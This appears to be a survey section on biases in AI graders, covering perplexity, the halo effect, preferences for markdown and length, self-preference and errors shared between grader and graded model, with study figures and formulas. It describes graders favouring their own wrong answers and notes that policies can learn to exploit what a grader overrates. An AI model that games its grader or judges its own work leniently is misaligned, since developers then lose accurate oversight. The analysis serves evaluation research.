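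In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often graders and people picked each answer. As the difference grew, every model's verdicts shifted more than people's did, whether or not one of the answers was the grader's own. Because a model's own text usually has lower perplexity for that model, the team suggested that perplexity might explain why graders favour their own answers.

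The comparison with people matters because predictable text may be better. Typos, sudden changes of subject and wrong steps in an argument tend to raise perplexity, and people mark them down too. A grader that penalizes high-perplexity text more than people do could still be justified if it detects errors that people miss.

Later tests suggest that predictability is at most part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of answers that each grader found most predictable (those with the lowest perplexity). If perplexity were the whole cause, graders should have treated their own answers and other models' answers alike within that group, giving a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.03 on health questions but 1.48 on coding problems. Perplexity still varied within the group, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole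 coding result.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a panel of model graders preferred stories by reasoning models to stories by other models in 59 of 60 pairs, while people did so only 55.2% of the time. The reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the graders, meaning they were less predictable to that model. This suggests that the panel wasn't favoring predictable text, but perplexities from one grader can't establish that for the whole panel. A more direct test would make the same answer more or less predictable, for instance by swapping common words for rare ones, and see whether its score changed.

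### One impression across a rubric

Separate criteria in a rubric are meant to keep good style from raising the correctness score. But human raters often let one impression influence their scores on every criterion, a tendency known as the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four graders compared each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, even though the most complete answer is often not the most concise.

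The team also tested whether the criteria explained the overall verdict $o_i$, by fitting

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the score of answer $i$ on criterion $j$. They tried a second version with squares and products of the scores and kept the better fit. The criteria left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% with reasoning and up to 90% without it.

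A halo effect alone would not produce both results, because if one impression determined the five scores and the verdict, the scores would predict the verdict almost perfectly. The part of the verdict that the scores don't explain must come from something else, such as random variation or considerations outside the rubric. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" when they could not extract an answer, which may have raised the figures for graders that followed the format badly. All four graders are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

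Good answers tend to be good in several ways, so high correlations between scores on different criteria do not prove a halo effect. In Sunkavalli's essay study, these correlations were 0.48 to 0.79 for model graders and 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human readers. A better measure removes what the essay's quality predicts from the scores and correlates what remains. On this measure, the model graders averaged 0.26, while the human readers ranged from about zero on one set of essays to 0.26 on another. But when Sunkavalli calibrated graders and readers jointly, the human figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, higher than the graders'. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that model graders have a stronger halo effect than people.

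A common precaution is to have the grader judge one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of models stayed the same. Separate prompts may not be enough, because the grader still reads the same polished text each time.

### Layout and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effects of layout and length separately. For 50 questions, a model wrote the same answer in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Five graders compared the two versions in both orders. The score for style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown every time. A second set of 50 pairs matched an answer with a longer version meant to add no new facts.

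| Grader | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five graders clearly favoured markdown. Their preferences on length varied more, but with 50 pairs the margin of error is up to 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance. In another 25 pairs, Soumik paired a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and all five graders chose the full answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that Claude and GPT-4o respond to content, but a preference for longer answers could also explain the result for the other three.

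Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the layout pairs to check whether the graders' preference for markdown was justified. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73 to 97% for the other four graders. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so they had no clear shared preference. The sample is small, but the largest gap between the people and a grader, 40 points, is hard to attribute to chance.

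The bias also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, but their scores on creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. Headings and lists may help readers of technical answers, which would make part of the preference reasonable.

Soumik compared nine grading strategies, including a plain baseline prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the style bias most consistently, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No strategy reduced length bias in every model.

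The strategy that agreed best with people did so without removing the style bias. It combined reasoning with a rubric, ran each comparison in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. Claude's agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, yet its style bias went up slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, probably in part because its share of ties rose from 4% to 16%, closer to the 24% of pairs that people called ties. On LLMBar, where every pair has a winner, the same strategy cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

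*The Comparative Trap* (2025) found that comparing answers side by side may strengthen biases toward presentation. General leniency cancels out in a comparison because it helps both answers, but a preference for one layout still favors the answer that uses it. Differences in layout are also easier to notice when the answers appear together.

### Finding biases from disagreements

Soumik chose in advance which biases to test. *Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead looked for features that explain why people and graders disagree. The team then took cases where people and the grader agreed, rewrote answers to add one of those features, and counted how often the verdict changed.

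EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reported the preprint's figures in November 2026. The search for biases used 1,830 unanimous disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts for lists and, in a separate test, 36.6% when the length changed.

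Since the original verdicts matched people's preferences, each reversal creates a new disagreement with people unless the rewrite would also have changed their minds. A rewrite may sometimes do so, because turning an answer into a comprehensive list or focusing it on implementation can add useful content as well as change its form. Some verdicts would also change between runs without any rewriting, so a reversal rate of 8% may reflect little bias. The team's correction, which estimates the effect of each feature by regression and subtracts it, undid 31.8% of the bias-driven changes without retraining the grader.

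### Papers written by models

In real peer review, most of the apparent favour towards AI-assisted papers came from score compression. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) found a preference that compression does not explain so easily. The study took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write a new paper from the keywords of each. DeepSeek-R1 then simulated the whole review process, with three reviewers, an author reply and an area chair.

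The AI-written papers averaged 6.21 points and the human-written ones 5.94. In comparisons between papers with the same keywords, the AI-written one won 66% of the time and lost 26%. With a pass mark of 6, the simulated conference accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The pattern also appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers. Compression alone would have made the scores more alike, without giving AI-written papers such a lead.

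People did not share the graders' strong preference for the AI-written papers. On the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps, they chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. If two people judged each pair, as those percentages suggest, the human papers won 17 verdicts to 10, a difference that could be due to chance. The result casts doubt on the graders' preference but does not show that the human papers were better.

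Content may explain part of the score gap between AI-written and human papers. The models predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments, and invented results can be tidier than real ones. A second test came closer to isolating style by having a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had rephrased 40% of the text. That gain is almost as large as the original gap, although some of the rephrasing may have made the arguments clearer.

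The AI-written papers were shorter, so greater length does not explain the preference for them. They used a more varied vocabulary, with distinct words making up 43% of the text, compared with 26% in the human papers. But this share falls as any text gets longer, so the difference in length probably exaggerates the difference in vocabulary.

Tone may also affect scores. Human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more negative words, such as those common in work on risks and attacks. AI-written papers with more of these words scored higher, and their abstracts stayed positive in tone throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that the graders penalize critical framing, though the correlation could also reflect other differences between the papers.

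### Why closer answers give style more weight

A constant taste for style can cost more discrimination as policies improve. Suppose a grader sees quality perfectly but adds a bonus of $b$ points to the better-presented answer in each pair. If presentation is unrelated to quality, the bonus goes to the worse answer half the time, and it then reverses the order whenever the gap in quality is smaller than $b$. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$,

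$$D = 1 - \tfrac12 P(|\text{gap}| < b) = \tfrac32 - \Phi(b/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here is $D$ for some invented values of $b$ and $\sigma$.

| | Old answers, $\sigma$ = 4 | New answers, $\sigma$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader, $b$ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| New grader, $b$ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

If the style bonus stays the same, discrimination falls from 0.90 to 0.66. Halving the bonus does not prevent a decline, because $D$ depends only on the ratio $b/\sigma$ and the gaps in quality have shrunk fourfold. The argument therefore supports the moving-answer claim but not the fixed-answer claim.

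This is range restriction with a systematic error instead of a random one. Suppose two policies are equally good, but one always formats its answers better. The old grader would prefer that policy in 60% of comparisons when $\sigma$ is 4 and in 84% when $\sigma$ is 1. Grading more questions would not change these rates.

The effect could be weaker if policies converged on the same style, so that the bonus rarely applied, or if graders' preference for style shrank as fast as the gap in quality between answers.

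### Whether stronger graders are less swayed

Researchers have tested length and order effects on recent models, but the layout measurements above come from older ones. In the grader-replacement study by Yang and colleagues, padding and answer order had less influence on the more accurate graders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports related checks on 21 graders, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. Order bias, measured as how far the first answer's win share was from one half, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B.

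Newer models sometimes showed more order bias than older ones in the same family. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias of 0.038 was also higher than its predecessor's. Small and cheap models had the most bias, so capability still seems to help overall.

The length result does not rule out a preference for longer answers. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of only 0.001, yet it strongly favoured longer versions in Soumik's test. Ordinary pairs differ in much besides length, so the correlation can miss a preference for longer answers if those answers are worse in other ways. Norman and colleagues also used a single grading prompt and caution against generalising from it.

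For layout, by contrast, the little evidence available suggests that more capable graders have a stronger preference. The three graders that most preferred markdown in Soumik's test, the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4, matched 80 to 84% of the labels when Norman and colleagues ran them on JudgeBench. Llama and GPT-4o, whose preference was weaker, matched about 67%. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the cause could be post-training on heavily formatted answers rather than capability. Still, a grader can evidently be better at finding errors and also have a strong preference for markdown.

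Strong graders also do poorly on tests designed to exploit biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covered twelve biases and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several of them. In *BiasScope* (2026), four of five strong graders did no better than chance on a harder version of JudgeBench built around biases found by an automated search. These tests target weak points, so they overstate how often a grader would fail on ordinary answers. They are more relevant to training, where a policy can learn to produce whatever its grader overrates.

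## Preference for the grader's own answers

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers. It can arise whenever a model grades its own answers alongside those of other models, which developers often have it do to rank models or choose among drafts. Self-preference is legitimate when the grader's answer is better and harmful when the other answer is objectively better, and only the harmful kind lowers discrimination. A strong model's answers are often right, so it should choose them often, and a high share of such choices does not prove bias.

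Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples made models much better at recognising their own summaries, and across different kinds of fine-tuning, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. The researchers called this initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Because summaries have no single right answer, it is hard to say how much of the preference was harmful.

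### Questions with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each of eleven graders from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The graders saw each pair in both orders and gave only a verdict.

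Models that were better at solving questions also tended to be better at grading answers to them. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for code. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such a pair, that answer was right 97% of the time in mathematics and about 85% of the time in knowledge and code.

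The picture changes when the grader's own answer is wrong. For a set of opponents $O$, Chen and colleagues define the harmful rate as

$$H = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\frac{\text{pairs where the grader is wrong, } o \text{ is right, and the grader picks itself}}{\text{pairs where the grader is wrong and } o \text{ is right}}.$$

From Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-72B, $H$ rose from 57.5% to 86.2% on MATH500 and from 53.7% to 73.5% on MMLU. For the Llama graders, $H$ stayed between 30% and 39% on MATH500. The link between $H$ and capability was weaker for code.

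The 86% average is based on few cases. It gives each opponent equal weight, although a weak opponent rarely solves a problem that a 72-billion-parameter model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer every time against the five weakest opponents, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The tables also contradict each other in places. Against Phi-3.5, one table shows Qwen2.5-72B choosing its own answer in every case where that answer was wrong, while another shows that its own answer was right every time it chose it.

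A grader can have a high harmful rate without preferring its own text. If it solves the question again and repeats its mistake, it will choose its own answer, but it would choose the same wrong answer from another model. The rate also depends heavily on the opponent. On MMLU, ten of the eleven graders wrongly preferred their own answers more often against Llama 3.2 1B than against GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5-72B's rates were 100% and 21%. A very small model may pick the right option but explain it poorly, which could reasonably mislead a grader that reads the explanation.

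### Whether total harm rises with capability

The harmful rate is calculated only over cases where the grader made a mistake. Strong models make fewer mistakes, so the rate can rise while the total number of harmful choices falls.

Chen and colleagues do not tabulate how often each grader answered wrongly, but their figures limit how many harmful choices it could have made, because every harmful choice is also a grading error. On MATH500 pairs with one right answer, Qwen2.5-3B failed to pick the right one 45.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 7.6% of the time, so harmful choices cannot exceed those shares of the pairs. The maximum for the 72B model is a sixth of that for the 3B model, although its harmful rate is 1.5 times as high.

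A rerun of the experiment by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, gives a more direct estimate. It reports both a harmful rate and the number of cases in which the grader's answer was wrong. The rates average the probability that the grader assigns to its own answer, so they differ from the ones above. Multiplying the rate by the number of cases gives the expected number of harmful choices.

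| Grader | Cases, MATH500 | Harmful rate | Harmful choices | Cases, MMLU | Harmful rate | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71 | 48.1% | 34 | 173 | 53.9% | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 49.7% | 14 | 111 | 52.8% | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 35.7% | 10 | 70 | 60.0% | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24 | 49.1% | 12 | 66 | 67.6% | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 54.1% | 11 | 50 | 62.0% | 31 |

More capable graders tend to do less total harm, with knowledge questions as a partial exception. Total harm fell by about two thirds from the smallest to the largest Qwen model on both MATH500 and MMLU. Between the 3B Llama model and Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 44 to 11 on MATH500 but hardly changed on MMLU (39 to 38). The larger Gemma model made about as many harmful choices as the smaller one on MATH500 and more on MMLU, but the two models also answered about the same number of questions wrongly.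 The pooled MATH500 rate for Qwen2.5-72B is 54%, far below the 86% average over opponents.

### Comparison with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues added a control to test whether authorship matters. For each question the grader had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the opponent's right answer. If the grader chose the substitute as often as it had chosen its own answer, the original choice reflected trouble with the question. The excess is the rate at which the grader chose its own wrong answers minus the rate at which it chose the substitutes.

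After controlling for how often graders also favored other models' wrong answers, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, a difference of 20 percentage points.

The substitute may be a worse answer or more obviously wrong. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were noisier but similar, which suggests that agreement on the final answer does not explain all of the excess.

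The 10.4% average includes many weak graders with no excess. On MMLU, the excess rose with size in all three families: from 2.8 to 19.3 points for Qwen2.5, from −12.6 to 23.3 for Llama and from −5.9 to 0.9 for Gemma. On MATH500, the Llama graders showed no excess at any size. Larger Qwen graders made fewer harmful choices on MMLU, falling from 93 for the smallest to 31 for the largest, but authorship accounted for a growing share of them. Multiplying the excess by the number of cases attributes about 5, 11, 9, 11 and 10 harmful choices to authorship for the five graders, from smallest to largest.

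The same control resolves an apparent conflict with Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, who found less self-preference in larger models. They measured how much more often a grader chose its own answer than a panel of three other models did, on open-ended requests. The gap was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. In the notation of Roytburg and colleagues, slightly simplified, such a gap equals

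$$(1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l),$$

where $a$ is the share of comparisons that the grader's answer deserves to win, $h$ is how often the grader picks its own answer when it deserves to lose, and $l$ is how often it does so when it deserves to win. A grader that flips a coin has $h = l = ½$, and the gap becomes $½ - a$. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, it shows a bias of 42 points without any preference for itself.

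This appears to have happened with the smallest model. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same data, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent throughout.

| Grader | Prefers its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
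| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

Larger graders were less likely to choose their own answer when it was worse, but a larger share of their remaining errors depended on who had written the answer. Other models supplied the quality labels, so some of the apparent preference for their own answers could be reasonable disagreement with those models. The MMLU result does not have this weakness.

### Self-preference in GPT-5 and Claude 4.5

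The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, tests twelve graders, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. For code, each grader judged whether an answer would pass a given test, and running the code gave the correct label. The measure of self-preference is the grader's false-acceptance rate on its own answers divided by its rate on unrelated models' answers, so 1 means no self-preference.

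GPT-5's ratio was 20, with a 95% interval from 17 to 25. The ratio was 6.0 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio can be very large when a grader passes almost none of the other models' failures. For example, a grader that passed 2% of other models' failures and 40% of its own would have a ratio of 20.

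Pombal and colleagues compared answers that the twelve graders had found about equally hard to judge, because GPT-5's own failures may be harder to spot. The ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and it was zero in the easiest. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with an interval that included no bias. On health questions, which used a panel of graders instead of gold labels, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 too high after a correction for its general severity.

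These results show that a very accurate grader can still be especially prone to overlooking its own failures. They do not establish whether this tendency changes with capability, because the twelve models come from five families and the ratios vary greatly between tasks. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failed code too readily but showed no clear self-preference on health questions.

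### The role of self-recognition

Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On code, the self-preference ratio for the models' own answers was 1.88 when they claimed the answer and 0.72 when they did not. This fits the recognition hypothesis, but a model may instead tend to claim any answer it finds convincing, and would then claim the same answers that it overrates.

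A model grader's preference for its own answers depends little on seeing its name on them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own medical answers with how outside graders ranked the same answers. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside graders did, even with the names hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. The study therefore describes the bias as an affinity for a certain kind of output. Predictable wording accounts for at most part of the bias.

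The original evidence from summaries has weakened. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the graders chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own. Those summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than the graders' own, even though they also lost to the reference. The retest did not include the fine-tuning experiment, so the correlation between recognition and preference still stands.

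### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a grader has no legitimate reason to prefer its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 20 models and 100 everyday requests. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point.

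Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The study recorded self-preference only when the grader chose its own answer both times. It then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same grader chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers:

$$\beta = P_{\text{own}} - P_{\text{baseline}}.$$

Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves, and three showed no reliable bias. These are some of the results.

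| Grader | Own answer chosen | Baseline | $\beta$ | Picks the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −0.102 | 51% |
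| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

The last column comes from a separate test on 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger capabilities often go with larger self-preference, but there is little support for this in their data. The correlation between the last column and $\beta$ is about 0.17 across the 20 models and about 0.15 among the 13 that scored at least 80%, and neither differs reliably from zero. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

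The size of $\beta$ also depends on how consistent the grader is. By the study's formula, each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn. A grader that always keeps its choice when the order changes therefore has a baseline of 50%. In general, the baseline is half the share of pairs judged consistently. If that share is $c$ and equals the grader's consistency on its own answers, and if the grader picks itself in a share $s$ of its consistent choices, then

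$$\beta = c\,(s - \tfrac12).$$

Llama 3.2 3B was consistent on about 1.4% of pairs, so its $\beta$ could hardly move beyond 0.007 in either direction, and its near-zero bias is not evidence about its preferences. Weak graders more often change their choice when the answer order changes, so self-preference measured this way can appear to grow with capability even if $s$ stays the same. However, consistency does not fully track skill in these data. GLM-4.5-Air was consistent on about 83% of equal pairs but picked the clearly better answer only 52% of the time. This combination is odd and casts some doubt on one of the two tests.

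The formula also shows that subtracting the baseline does not remove a grader's general tastes, although the study presents it as a correction for them. A grader that prefers long answers and writes long answers will favour its own, even if it has no special preference for its own text. Averaging over both roles cancels these tastes out of the baseline, but they remain in the comparisons with the grader's own answers. Checking how other graders judge the same pairs would be a better control.

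These results also depend on two models' scores to determine which answers are equal in quality. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, and their classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched people's on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. If the two models underrate LongCat's answers, some of its apparent bias is a justified preference for better answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Gemma models both come from Google, and if Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, Gemma's true self-preference is larger than measured. LongCat's measured bias stayed between 0.27 and 0.34 and Claude's stayed near −0.2 under tighter and looser definitions of equality, but those definitions relied on the same two models' scores.

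### Reasoning before the verdict

A grader that reasons before giving its verdict has a chance to detect its own mistake. Chen and colleagues tested this by having five models give their verdicts directly, then after step-by-step reasoning. They also tested long reasoning, using separate models that DeepSeek had made by distilling its reasoning model R1 into similar base models. The table shows the average harmful rate over the five.

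| Questions | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The smaller gain on knowledge questions makes sense, because reasoning can help a model find a faulty calculation but can't supply a fact the model lacks. The long-reasoning models also wrote their own answers and failed on different questions, so part of the change may come from differences in the cases. Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the 86% rate, was not among the five models.

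Later results are less encouraging. In the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on MATH500 only from 49.7% to 46.6% and raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 35.7% to 45.9%. For both models, the gap between this rate and the rate for other models' wrong answers grew. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on instruction following, though their intervals were wide. Reasoning can make a grader more accurate overall and still leave it more lenient towards its own answers than towards those of other models.

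### Forced choices on separate criteria

To limit the halo effect of a familiar style, Yang, Hu and colleagues tried a different prompt on four graders with high self-preference: LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models. They asked each grader to choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing the better answer overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, whereas asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised it slightly.

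Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by less than 20% on average. The printed prompt also asks for only a single letter, so the output doesn't show whether the grader made the five choices. Yang, Hu and colleagues report that the graders remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. But a prompt that made them reverse their verdicts more often on close pairs would also shrink $\beta$, so a fair test should report consistency before and after the change.

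Rewriting the answers can also reduce self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, a third model rewrote both answers in the same lively style, and the self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting every answer is expensive and may introduce errors.

A panel of graders avoids that step. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a majority vote of five models from different families, including GPT-5 itself, the ratio on GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4.2. Some of the bias remained because the panel members accepted some of the same failed code.

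## Errors that grader and graded model share

The panel of five graders still passed some of GPT-5's failed code, although four of its members came from other families. So a grader can overlook mistakes in answers it did not write. Under the same-lineage claim, this problem should grow as models improve if the grader is related to the model that wrote the answer.

### How related models come to share mistakes

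Two models built on the same base model start with the same stored knowledge. Later training tends to change this knowledge less than it changes how the models answer, so a fact missing from the base will often be missing from both. Successive versions of a model sometimes share a base. A developer who trains a new version from scratch is still likely to reuse much of the old data and human feedback. But developers try to remove the failures they notice, so the errors that two versions still share may be mostly ones the developers missed.

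Distillation passes on mistakes more directly, because the student model learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, including the wrong ones. The student also picks up the teacher's style. Overlapping training data is the weakest and most common link between models. If two companies both train on the public web, their models can learn the same popular misconceptions without any other connection.

### How many errors a shared mistake hides

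A comment on a forum post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes the simplest way a grader can miss an error it shares with the graded model. The grader implicitly answers the question itself and compares its answer with the one it is grading. If it would have made the same mistake, the two answers match and it accepts the wrong answer.

Suppose that policy and grader each err on a share $p$ of questions, and that their errors have correlation $\varphi$. Independent models would both err on $p^2$ of the questions. Correlation adds $\varphi$ times the variance of a yes-or-no variable, which is $p(1-p)$:

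$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p).$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the share of the policy's errors on which the grader would err too. If the grader passes a wrong answer in exactly those cases, the share it misses is

$$m = p + \varphi(1-p).$$

| Error rate $p$ | Error correlation $\varphi$ | Share of errors missed | Answers that are wrong and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
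| 10% | 0.3 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 61% | 1.2% |

If the correlation $\varphi$ stays at 0.3 while the error rate $p$ falls from 10% to 2%, the grader misses a smaller share of errors. The same-lineage claim therefore requires the correlation to rise fast enough as errors become rarer. The share of errors that the grader catches is $(1-p)(1-\varphi)$, so the missed share grows only if $1-\varphi$ shrinks by a larger factor than accuracy, $1-p$, grows. In this example, $\varphi$ would have to exceed 0.36. Even if the missed share rose to 61%, undetected errors would fall from 3.7% of all answers to 1.2%.

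Grader and policy often differ in skill. With a grader that errs at rate $g$, the missed share is

$$g + \varphi\sqrt{g(1-g)\,\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a grader that errs 2% of the time misses 15% of the errors of a policy that errs 10% of the time. If the two swap roles, the weaker model misses 73% of the stronger one's errors.

The analysis so far treats grading as a form of solving, which it often is not. Let $a$ be the chance that the grader passes a wrong answer to a question it would have got wrong itself, and $b$ the chance that it passes a wrong answer to a question it would have solved correctly. The missed share is then $am + b(1-m)$, and the simple formula is the case $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Where checking is easier than solving, $a$ is lower. A model that cannot factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors, and a model that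 can run tests can check a program without knowing how to write it. $a$ also falls when a question has many possible wrong answers, since two models that both fail may give different answers, and the grader can then notice the mismatch. $b$ is above zero when a persuasive answer misleads a grader that could have solved the question, as happened when Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's 25/36. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the increase from 37% to 61% in the table becomes an increase from 25% to 34%.

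### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Raw agreement says little about shared mistakes, because accurate models agree anyway. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, and two that are right half the time on only 50%. Error consistency, a measure from research on image classifiers, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, subtracts the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible excess:

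$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

When the two models are equally accurate, $k$ equals the correlation $\varphi$ in the formula above.

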